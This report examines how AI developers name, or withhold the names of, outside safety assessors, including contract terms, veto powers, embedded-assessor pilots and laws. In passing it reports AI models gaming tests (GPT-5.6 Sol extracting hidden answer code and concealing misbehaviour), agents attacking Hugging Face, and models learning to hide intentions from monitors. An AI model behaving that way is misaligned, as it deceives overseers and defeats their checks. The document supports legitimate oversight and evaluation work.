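British and American rules require accounting firms to disclose who led an audit. AI developers and their assessors mostly decide for themselves whom to name, and they usually name organisations but not people. Readers can often learn that METR or Apollo Research examined a model, less often which of their staff did the work, and seldom which individual experts a developer consulted.

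### What developers disclose

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared eight developers' use of outside testers in November 2025, taking one leading model from each:

- OpenAI named nine organisations that had tested GPT-5. They included METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
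- Anthropic named the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research as testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5.
- Google DeepMind reported that civil society groups and companies had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for dangers such as cyberattacks, but it did not name them.
- xAI answered in a survey that it had commissioned outside tests of Grok 4. It did not name the testers either.
- Z.ai, a Chinese developer, named the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which answers to a government ministry.
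- Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba had not mentioned any outside assessment of Llama 4, R1 or Qwen3-Max.

Parts of this went out of date within months. Google DeepMind named several of its partners in a December 2025 post. In February and March 2026, Google and Meta joined Anthropic and OpenAI in an exercise run by METR. METR examined whether AI agents working inside the four companies could start operating on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It published the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which names all four companies.

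The table below combines the 2025 comparison with later documents. "None listed" means that the 2025 comparison lists no individual assessor for that developer.

| Developer | Outside assessment reported? | Organisations named? | Individuals named? | Does the assessor publish its own report? | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | GPT-4's red-teamers in 2023; not the biology experts who tested GPT-5 | Yes, for example METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | November 2026 |
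| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | None listed | Yes, for example METR on Anthropic's risk reports | November 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Not for Gemini 2.5 Pro; several partners in December 2025 | None listed | Yes, METR's report on four companies | February–March 2026 |
| Meta | Not for Llama 4; yes in 2026 | METR | None listed | Yes, METR's report on four companies | February–March 2026 |
| xAI | Yes, for Grok 4 | No | None listed | Allowed after company review | November 2025 |
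| Z.ai | Yes, for general safety issues | Yes | None listed | Allowed once the model is out | November 2025 |
| DeepSeek | No | No | None listed | METR, without the company's involvement | November 2025 |
| Alibaba | No | No | None listed | METR, without the company's involvement | November 2025 |

The xAI entry is the weakest because the only evidence for its outside tests is its own answer to the 2025 survey. xAI did not name the testers, so readers cannot ask them what they did or confirm that they exist. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June 2026, does not fill this gap. xAI did not return that year's survey, although Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai did. xAI has given METR access and free usage, but METR's list of evaluation reports includes none on an xAI model.

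METR's list also shows how much named assessment depends on a few willing developers. Of the 15 reports listed, dated from March 2023 to September 2026, METR produced 12 in partnership with the developer, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three, which it wrote without the developer's involvement, cover Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Both companies let anyone download many of their models, so an assessor needs no permission to test them and has no access to lose by signing a harsh report. But the assessor learns nothing about how the developer trains, monitors or uses its models internally.

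A developer that names its testers has not necessarily allowed more thorough testing. In the 2025 comparison, OpenAI named its testers, and the longest continuous access it gave an outside tester before release was between two and three weeks. Google DeepMind and xAI withheld names but reported longer access, between three and five weeks at Google DeepMind and more than five at xAI. Time is only one part of access, however. OpenAI also gave some testers a version of its model without the usual safety training, which Google DeepMind did not.

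The 2026 index gives OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment. It gives Meta a D+, xAI a D−, and Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba an F. These grades cover both the companies' own testing and outside testing, so they can't show whether naming assessors is associated with better assessment.

### What a name lets readers check

Most simply, readers can use an organisation's name to check whether it is independent. One of the nine organisations on OpenAI's list was Microsoft's AI red team, and Microsoft is among OpenAI's largest shareholders. If OpenAI had written only that nine outside groups had tested GPT-5, readers would have had no reason to trust one of them less than the rest. Because Z.ai disclosed that its tester belongs to the Chinese government, readers can likewise judge for themselves how independent the tester is.

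Naming an assessor can also let readers find out whether it was paid. OpenAI offers compensation to all its third-party assessors, and some decline. METR states publicly that it accepts no payment for its evaluations, so readers of a METR report know it is one of those that decline. Readers can't find this out about an anonymous panel of experts unless the developer tells them.

Naming an assessor is more useful when the assessor also publishes its own report, because readers can then compare two accounts of the same evidence. One example is METR's review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic had argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Its main evidence was a survey asking 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements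 to the tools around it. According to Anthropic, none thought it could.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes several problems with that evidence:

- Five employees had at first given a different answer, and Anthropic had followed up with them individually. This could have put pressure on them to say that the risk was low, although METR saw no sign that it did.
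- One of the five never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing response as a "no".
- The lowest probability that employees could choose was "<50%". Fifteen such answers are compatible with a chance of 1% or of 49%.
- The survey's title and wording may have nudged employees towards answers that made the model look less capable.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It based this judgment on its own tests of the model and on the lack of any credible report, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. It found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to support that conclusion. If METR had stayed anonymous and left Anthropic to summarise its findings, Anthropic could have truthfully written that an outside reviewer agreed with its conclusion, and readers would have missed most of what the reviewer said.

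METR published two versions of the review, one of Anthropic's original risk report and one that accounted for corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. METR (2026) recommends reading the first. Readers can compare the two to see which of METR's objections led to changes. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not. The next section covers such powers.

Google DeepMind's arrangement for Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't allow such a comparison. The outside testers chose their own methods and gave the company their analyses and raw data. Google DeepMind's experts then rated the severity of the harmful outputs and wrote the reports. The testers might have agreed with every rating, but readers couldn't ask them because they didn't know who the testers were.

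None of these checks needed the names of individuals. In its review, METR says only that Anthropic shared its private material with "a small team within METR", and readers can follow the criticism of the survey without knowing who wrote it. The strongest evidence for naming organisations therefore gives little support for naming their staff.

Knowing the assessor also helps less if readers don't know which company a finding is about. In the exercise with four developers, METR let the companies redact or anonymise their non-public information and tried not to invite comparisons between them. It also let any company withdraw without public notice before approving the use of its information, so the report names only the four that stayed, and readers can't tell whether others started.

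### Reasons for withholding names

The reasons developers give for secrecy usually concern evidence, not assessors' names. In November 2026, Anthropic said it had redacted an assessment by METR to remove information that could help other developers move faster. That reason may justify hiding a training method, but it doesn't apply to the name of the organisation that reviewed it. According to the 2025 comparison, Google DeepMind chose its testers for their expertise and paid them. The comparison gives no reason for leaving out their names.

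Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to outside evaluation by qualified, independent assessors, except when a model is no riskier than others already shown to be safe or when the company can't find an assessor after reasonable efforts. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the code covers assessors' expertise, access, time and resources, but not whether they are publicly named.

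One good reason for secrecy before a model's release is that a rival that learned METR was testing the model could guess that a launch was near. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality for the organisation's work. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with and when the tests will take place, and they refer to the project by a codename. This reason for secrecy largely disappears once the model is out, so it supports only a delay in naming the organisation.

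Reasons for protecting individuals can last longer. Someone who tests whether a model can help make a biological weapon may not want strangers to know about their expertise, and may fear harassment. A developer that withholds an organisation's name to protect its staff could instead name the organisation but not the staff.

### How assessors sign their work

METR has no single practice for naming assessors. It listed three contributors to its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, but the suggested citations for two reports on Anthropic that it published in November 2026 give only METR as the author. In its list of posts, METR mentions "a METR staff member" who spent three weeks attacking the systems with which Anthropic monitors its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Readers have a particular reason to want the name, or at least a description, of the person who does work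 like this. Finding only a few vulnerabilities in three weeks is much stronger evidence that the defences are fairly good if the attacker is a leading expert than if they are a beginner.

Leaving names off a report gives staff little privacy when the organisation is small. METR lists 25 members of its technical staff on its website, so a reader can narrow "a small team" down to a short list of candidates. Journalists and interviewers may also name the people involved. The podcast host Robert Wiblin, for example, identified Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra as the leaders of METR's study of the four companies. METR's conflict-of-interest policy partly substitutes for individual names, since METR undertakes to disclose in each company assessment any conflict that it could not remove, but readers have to trust METR to recognise the conflicts.

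Apollo Research also credits its assessments primarily to the organisation. Developers often include its findings in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. Apollo publishes its own summaries on its *Scheming research* page, where readers can compare them with the developers' versions. One from July 2026 covers GPT-5.6 Sol, which Apollo tested for deception and sabotage. In its research papers, Apollo follows the academic custom of listing individual authors, as in Højmark and colleagues' *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), which it wrote with OpenAI.

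SecureBio's work shows the same division. It introduced its Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions on laboratory work with viruses, in a research paper with named authors. When OpenAI used the test to assess GPT-5, it credited SecureBio as an organisation.

The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI generally publish their evaluations in the institute's name, as government bodies tend to do. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits the two institutes' teams, which tested its systems at several stages of development. Anthropic values the teams' knowledge of cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling, and some people with that background may have security reasons to stay out of public view. The public can also hold elected governments responsible for what these institutes publish without knowing who ran the tests.

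Researchers in this field are thus more likely to sign a paper about a general method than a verdict on a particular company. This is understandable, because a paper helps their careers and a harsh verdict could damage them. But readers have to take much of a verdict on trust, while they can often check a method themselves.

The Future of Life Institute names the seven experts who graded the companies for its index in 2026, among them the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and publishes short biographies of them. As a compromise, it keeps their individual grades confidential and publishes only the average. If six experts gave a company a C and the seventh gave it an F, the average would fall from 2.0 to about 1.7, but neither the company nor the public could tell who gave the F. The public can therefore judge the panel's expertise but not how leniently each member grades. The panel also had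 less to lose than many assessors, because the index relies on public documents and survey answers, and the developers do not choose the graders.

### Experts who work as individuals

Experts whom a developer recruits individually have no organisation to represent them in public. OpenAI thanked GPT-4's outside red-teamers by name in its 2023 technical report, and added that taking part did not mean endorsing OpenAI's policies or its plans to release the model. Two years later, OpenAI described the biology experts who tested GPT-5 only as a panel.

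The two cases don't establish a trend, since OpenAI may have had special reasons to protect people who tested a model's knowledge of biological weapons. The 2023 list let readers look up each participant's expertise and employer, but it didn't connect anyone to a finding. A red-teamer who had warned OpenAI against releasing GPT-4 appeared in the same list as one who had found nothing wrong. Naming people this way gives them credit, and perhaps lends the developer some of their prestige, but it doesn't let readers judge their work.

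### The embedded assessors of autumn 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring in embedded assessors after details emerged of how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Companies also pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture, on 18 September. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) names Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as the leader of the work, which includes red-teaming models and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Anthropic acknowledges in the announcement that there are no standards yet for how embedded assessors should report their findings.

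Four days later OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors. In one of them, the company asks for time to fix problems before an assessor makes them public, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026).

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six people and that the company cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic also named SecureBio as an evaluator, and said it was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic says evaluators should own no equity in the company they assess.

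OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, and each has a different task and a different plan for telling the public what it finds:

- Apollo Research will look for signs that models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI. Apollo plans two public reports.
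- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and cheating by its models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the length of the pilot as six weeks, starting in early December. Its public report can cover only released models, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.
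- METR plans two assessments, one of misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and one of the systems that monitor its models.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will help to monitor and debug training. OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

Goodfire is again an example of why readers benefit from knowing an assessor's name. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than independent assessment. Readers could not ask whether he is right if Goodfire had not been named.

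The developer and the assessors announced these arrangements before the work was finished, and in Transluce's case before it began. This makes a bad result harder to withhold. If Apollo's two reports don't appear, outsiders will know that something is missing and whom to ask. Companies could withdraw from METR's spring exercise without saying so publicly, so readers had no such warning.

A respected name can also lend a developer more credibility than the assessor's access justifies. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), AI safety researchers said that OpenAI's programme fell far short of the employee-like access chief executive Sam Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read internal Slack messages.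 OpenAI replied that the field has no standards for embedded evaluation. It said that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance.

The assessors have tried to prevent misunderstanding. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It will publish which requests for further access OpenAI granted or refused, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. Apollo considers its right to explain the limits of its work essential to the agreement. Readers need this information as much as the assessor's name, because a careful assessor that has seen very little can't offer much reassurance.

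Under these agreements, the developer knows much more than the public about the people involved. Transluce's announcement names no member of its embedded team, and Apollo's carries the byline "Apollo Research Team". But OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team before the pilot starts, and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest.

The imbalance matters most when an assessor changes jobs. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which normally restrict when individuals can move between the assessing organisation and the company it assesses. If an embedded assessor took a job at OpenAI a month after a favourable report, OpenAI and the assessor's former employer would know, but the public could notice only if it knew who had been on the team.

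### When the conclusion depends on a few people's judgement

The best case for naming individuals is METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, published on 5 November 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks on it, examining internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

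The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when the team included models from other companies. Under Anthropic's own safety policy, a doubling of the pace counts as a sign of "dramatically accelerated progress" if AI is plausibly the cause. The differences matter because defensible analyses fall on both sides of that threshold.

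METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both uncertain how to put it together. Readers have limited means of choosing between these interpretations, so they are relying heavily on the judgement of a few people. Knowing those people's past forecasts, training in statistics and any ties to Anthropic would help readers decide how much weight to give that judgement.

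In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, went further under her own name. A day later, she wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that Anthropic seemed already to have passed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. She said she had not seen the unredacted report and was not speaking for METR or the people who wrote it. Because she is named, readers can take her employer and limited access into account, look up her earlier predictions, and hold this one against her if it turns out to be wrong.

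## Who controls what an assessor may publish

Cotra could write freely about Anthropic's progress partly because she had not seen the confidential evidence. Her METR colleagues who had seen it could publish only what Anthropic did not redact. Most assessors accept some such restriction in return for access to an unreleased model or a company's internal records. Readers can learn from a name on a report whom to hold responsible for it, but not what that person had to leave out or whether the developer could have blocked a harsher version.

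### OpenAI's contract terms

In an appendix to its November 2025 post on external testing, OpenAI published what it describes as illustrative excerpts from its agreements with the outsiders who assess its models before release. They seem to come from at least two agreements, because one excerpt calls the assessor a "Supplier" and another a "Researcher", who has noticeably more freedom.

A supplier may use its work in research and academic publications if the use is not commercial, OpenAI has given advance written permission for any confidential information revealed, and OpenAI approves the text in writing before publication. The supplier therefore needs approval even for a text that contains nothing confidential. The excerpts set no deadline for OpenAI's answer and do not limit its reasons for refusing.

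Confidential information includes:

- whatever the supplier learns from OpenAI about its business, technology or research;
- the supplier's own work product, which would include its findings;
- OpenAI's unreleased models and their outputs;
- the terms of the agreement.

Because of the last item, a supplier that found the terms too restrictive would need OpenAI's permission to disclose them. The definition excludes information that is already public, that the supplier already had, or that it lawfully got from someone else.

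A model's release only partly loosens these restrictions. A model counts as unreleased if the public cannot use it on the date the supplier proposes to publish. Results from a test in May may therefore lose this protection when the model comes out in June. But the definition applies to each version separately, and assessors often test versions that are never released, such as GPT-5 without its safeguards. Findings about those versions stay confidential after the launch.

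| What the assessor wants to publish | Supplier's terms | Researcher's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Results from the version that the public can use | Needs OpenAI's written approval | Needs no approval for non-commercial research |
| Results from a version that OpenAI never released | Needs written approval | Needs written approval for two years, or longer for a trade secret |
| Internal information that OpenAI shared | Needs written approval | Needs written approval for two years, or longer for a trade secret |

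The two-year limit is of little use to someone deciding whether to trust a new model, because the developer will probably have replaced the model by then.

OpenAI says that it uses its power of approval to check for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that it never makes payment depend on an assessment's results. Both checks are reasonable, but a disagreement about whether a risk is low or moderate can easily turn into an argument about accuracy. OpenAI also chooses what to include in its own account of outside tests. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), the company said it reports assessors' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant".

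### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol that begins with a note on METR's independence. METR had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the post. Readers have reason to ask what the communications team was checking, since its job is to look after the company's image, while lawyers might check a draft for trade secrets.

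METR explains in a footnote that it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company's review would look for confidential material and would not judge METR's conclusions about safety. METR says it changed no conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review, and that it could freely publish anything based only on information that had since become public. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

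METR's findings show how much this right could cover. METR had tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of software task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The result depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating:

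- about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours;
- 71 hours if METR discarded those attempts, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours;
- more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success, which is beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably.

METR considered none of these figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. It was also somewhat reassured by incidents of misbehaviour that OpenAI had detected internally and reported to METR, reasoning that a company that notices these would probably notice something worse. METR's main judgements about risk depended partly on material from OpenAI, some of it probably not public. If METR had reached the opposite conclusions from the same material, OpenAI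 could have stopped it from publishing them.

OpenAI approved a lot of unflattering material, including the finding that its model had cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and the footnote about its own legal powers. This supports METR's account of a light review. But METR's assurance covers only changes made because of the review. People who know a communications team will read their draft may soften it beforehand, perhaps without noticing. METR's overall verdict was also fairly reassuring, so the case doesn't show how OpenAI would have treated an alarming one.

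Developers who can veto publication can distort the public record without changing a word of any report. Suppose assessors complete 20 assessments, four of them alarming, and developers block two of those four. Readers will see 18 reports, of which 11% are alarming, compared with 20% of all the assessments completed. The assessors named on the 18 published reports can still truthfully say that nobody interfered with their conclusions.

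### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic writes its own risk reports, and METR has published reviews of several of them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. METR agreed that the risk was low but had reservations about some of the reasoning.

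An appendix describes METR's access in enough detail for readers to judge how thorough the review could be. METR saw the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and samples of test data. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions about how the company had trained and tested the models. METR published the list but could not publish the answers. It planned to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but had done only one interview when it published.

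Anthropic at first said that its training put negligible pressure on the models' written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to keep bad intentions out of its reasoning, where monitors would look for them. When METR asked for details in a follow-up question, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether it had balanced its commercial interests fairly against the public's interest, and whether any hidden passage affected METR's disagreements with the report. It found the redactions justified and confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one in the public version. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added some information about evidence it had withheld. Readers can't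 judge a hidden passage, so a check by an assessor who has seen both versions is useful, provided they know who the assessor is and trust it.

Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication too, under a mutual non-disclosure agreement and a similar informal understanding, and made no changes to it. But during the months of discussion beforehand, Anthropic had dealt with many of METR's original criticisms by improving its own report. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version lists three significant and nine minor. The improvements were good, but readers who saw only the published version would underestimate how much METR had found wrong.

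METR avoided this problem when it published two versions of its review of Anthropic's February 2026 report. In the first, METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the company's conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. Anthropic did not use its veto, which is better evidence that a developer will tolerate criticism than the GPT-5.6 Sol case, although METR still accepted the conclusion on other evidence. Even when the developer has no veto, as is reportedly the case with METR's embedded team at Anthropic, readers may be unable to judge the assessor's reasoning if the developer heavily redacts the evidence, as Anthropic did in November.

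### Terms for OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI has given at least one of its embedded assessors, Transluce, more control than the 2025 contract excerpts offered. Transluce has editorial control over its report on OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour, takes no payment for the work, and can say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Constantin reports that developers may request redactions under principles OpenAI published in September 2026.

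OpenAI will still see the report first and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and "other non-public information", which could cover most of what an embedded assessor learns. If they disagree about a redaction, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board that receives the unredacted findings. The ban on publishing results about internal models is a real loss to readers, because Transluce will study at least one such model and nobody outside can test it independently.

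A developer can also influence a report by controlling what the assessor hears. According to NPR, if an OpenAI employee approaches Apollo Research and OpenAI has not approved that employee in advance, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This would probably deter an employee who wants to report a problem discreetly. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can get statements from the company about things they learn informally, but an official statement may be more guarded than the original conversation.

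### The assessors' own standards

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September 2026 sets out its signatories' minimum conditions for credible embedded assessment. Assessors should have full editorial control and be able to describe their methods, access and terms. Developers should limit the scope of non-disclosure agreements and let assessors publish findings and evidence. Developers could ask for redactions, but only for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security or public safety. Assessors should also be able to speak to the developer's board without going through its managers, and to say where they disagree with each other or with employees.

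OpenAI's right to block METR's conclusions would not meet these conditions if it applied to embedded work. Transluce's pilot comes closer, but its ban on results about internal models is broader than the letter allows, unless one of the listed interests justifies it in a particular case.

The letter also asks that frontier AI companies not own or govern their assessors, do other significant business with them, or make their payment depend on what they find. Ordinary fees would still be acceptable. It does not ask for assessors' individual names. Because the letter accepts redactions for individual privacy, an assessor who feared harassment could presumably stay unnamed.

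The forum had published a more detailed standard, *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, in December 2025. It includes a checklist where assessors can record the conditions they worked under. METR, Transluce and SecureBio have begun to use the standard. Assessors are in effect writing rules for their own profession. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the forum.

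Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises AEF-1's rules on conflicts of interest. The checklist asks whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or its direct competitors. Someone who left the developer last month, recently finished a consulting job there or is considering a job offer can truthfully answer no. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman gives three examples:

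- An evaluator on METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist recorded no simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for this, so METR did not hide it, but a reader who saw only the checklist answer would have missed it.
- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and contributed to METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. His recent job there does not appear in the report's checklist.
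- Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI and contributed to its system card for GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.

These examples don't show that a past or prospective job changed any finding, but they do illustrate a benefit of naming individuals. Bak-Coleman could trace Cunningham's and Hewitt's ties because the reports credit them by name. He does not name the evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic, so his readers can't check whether Anthropic later hired that person.

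Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 forbids the developer under assessment from controlling the assessor but does not forbid its competitors from doing so. OpenAI could control an organisation that assesses Anthropic without breaking that rule, although the assessor would have to disclose any stake OpenAI held. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, though the public announcements do not show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The rules American heart specialists use for writing clinical guidelines are stricter. An expert with ties to the maker of a competing product can join the discussion but cannot vote on the relevant recommendations.

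Disclosure also does little to reduce the pressure on assessors who hope to be invited back. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes adding cooling-off periods and payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. It also proposes having auditors attest to public summaries, which would give them some control because they could refuse to sign a misleading one.

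### What the law requires

Legislators have focused much more on whether developers use outside assessors than on who those assessors are or what they can publish. The EU's code of practice, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act contain no rule like Britain's on naming audit partners.

| | Must developers use outside assessors? | Must they publicly name the organisation? | Must they publicly name individuals? | Must the public get the assessor's own report? |
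|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, for companies that sign it | Yes, with exceptions | No | No | No |
| California, SB 53 | No | No | No | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | No | No | No | No |

The EU code goes furthest, requiring a developer that signs it to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model the code covers. The report must explain the choice of outside assessor and include any available assessors' reports, as far as confidentiality obligations allow, so the AI Office will probably learn which organisation did the work. The public may get only a summary of the developer's report, without commercially sensitive information, and the code does not always require a summary.

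The code also gives some assessors firmer publication rights than OpenAI's supplier terms do. It commits developers to giving a number of independent assessors free access to models after release, unless a model is no riskier than others already shown to be safe. A developer may ask these assessors to follow its procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities, but the procedure cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days except in exceptional cases. The developer also promises not to retaliate against them for publishing. These rights apply to monitoring after release, not to confidential tests beforehand. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about the qualifications and independence that such assessors need.

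SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and how far third-party evaluators were involved. A developer could meet the second requirement by stating that two outside organisations had tested the model for biological and cyber risks. It would not have to name them, let them publish or explain what they could not examine.

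California's SB 53 does limit how developers can use this freedom. They can't make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which should deter them from reporting an alarming assessment as a reassuring one. If they redact a required document, they must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the original for five years. These rules apply to the developer's documents, so they don't help an assessor whose separate report the developer has blocked. Earlier drafts would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

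New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Legislators revised it in 2026 to follow California's law closely, and its requirements concerning third parties are similar.

Pressure to require AI assessments is growing. According to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, though lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes proposals from Congress, state legislatures, the executive branch and industry. It cautions that assessors still find it very hard to design tests that reliably measure what they want to know.

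A federal bill introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025 would set up a testing programme for advanced AI in the Department of Energy and encourage independent third-party assessments. It would not require anyone to publish the names of the people who carry them out. If a law made assessment compulsory but left publication to private contracts, developers would keep most of the control they have now.

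### How developers respond to published findings

Publication is meant partly to put pressure on developers to fix what assessors find. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, looks for public evidence that such evaluations matter. The researchers collected 449 reports on frontier models, published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. They counted 1,120 separate findings, of which 211 were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described a possible hazard of a kind recognised in developers' own safety policies.

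The researchers judged 179 findings to pose a significant risk and found no specific and proportionate public response from the company to 154 of them (86%). Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case led to binding action.

These figures probably understate how often developers act. A company's action counted as a response only if the company documented a specific measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. A developer that fixed a problem without announcing it, or fixed it before release and never mentioned the assessor, would count as unresponsive. But even if half of the 154 findings led to unannounced fixes, 77 significant findings, or 43%, would have had no effect. Casper signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, so he is not neutral in the debate about outside assessment, but readers can check the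 classifications against the published reports.

The study shows that a public report from an identifiable organisation often leads to no visible change, but it does not test whether naming assessors makes developers more responsive. It also leaves out reports that developers kept private, so it can't show whether they respond better to private criticism. METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report suggests that developers sometimes do, since Anthropic dealt with many of METR's objections before either document was published. However, the changes were mostly to the report, not to the model or its safeguards.

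Casper and colleagues compare AI assessment with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommend formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the fixes. OpenAI has tried a modest version of this. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, it asked outside assessors to review its method of estimating how dangerous the model could become if someone retrained it for harmful purposes. OpenAI then published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires developers to publish such a response.

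## Pressure on named assessors

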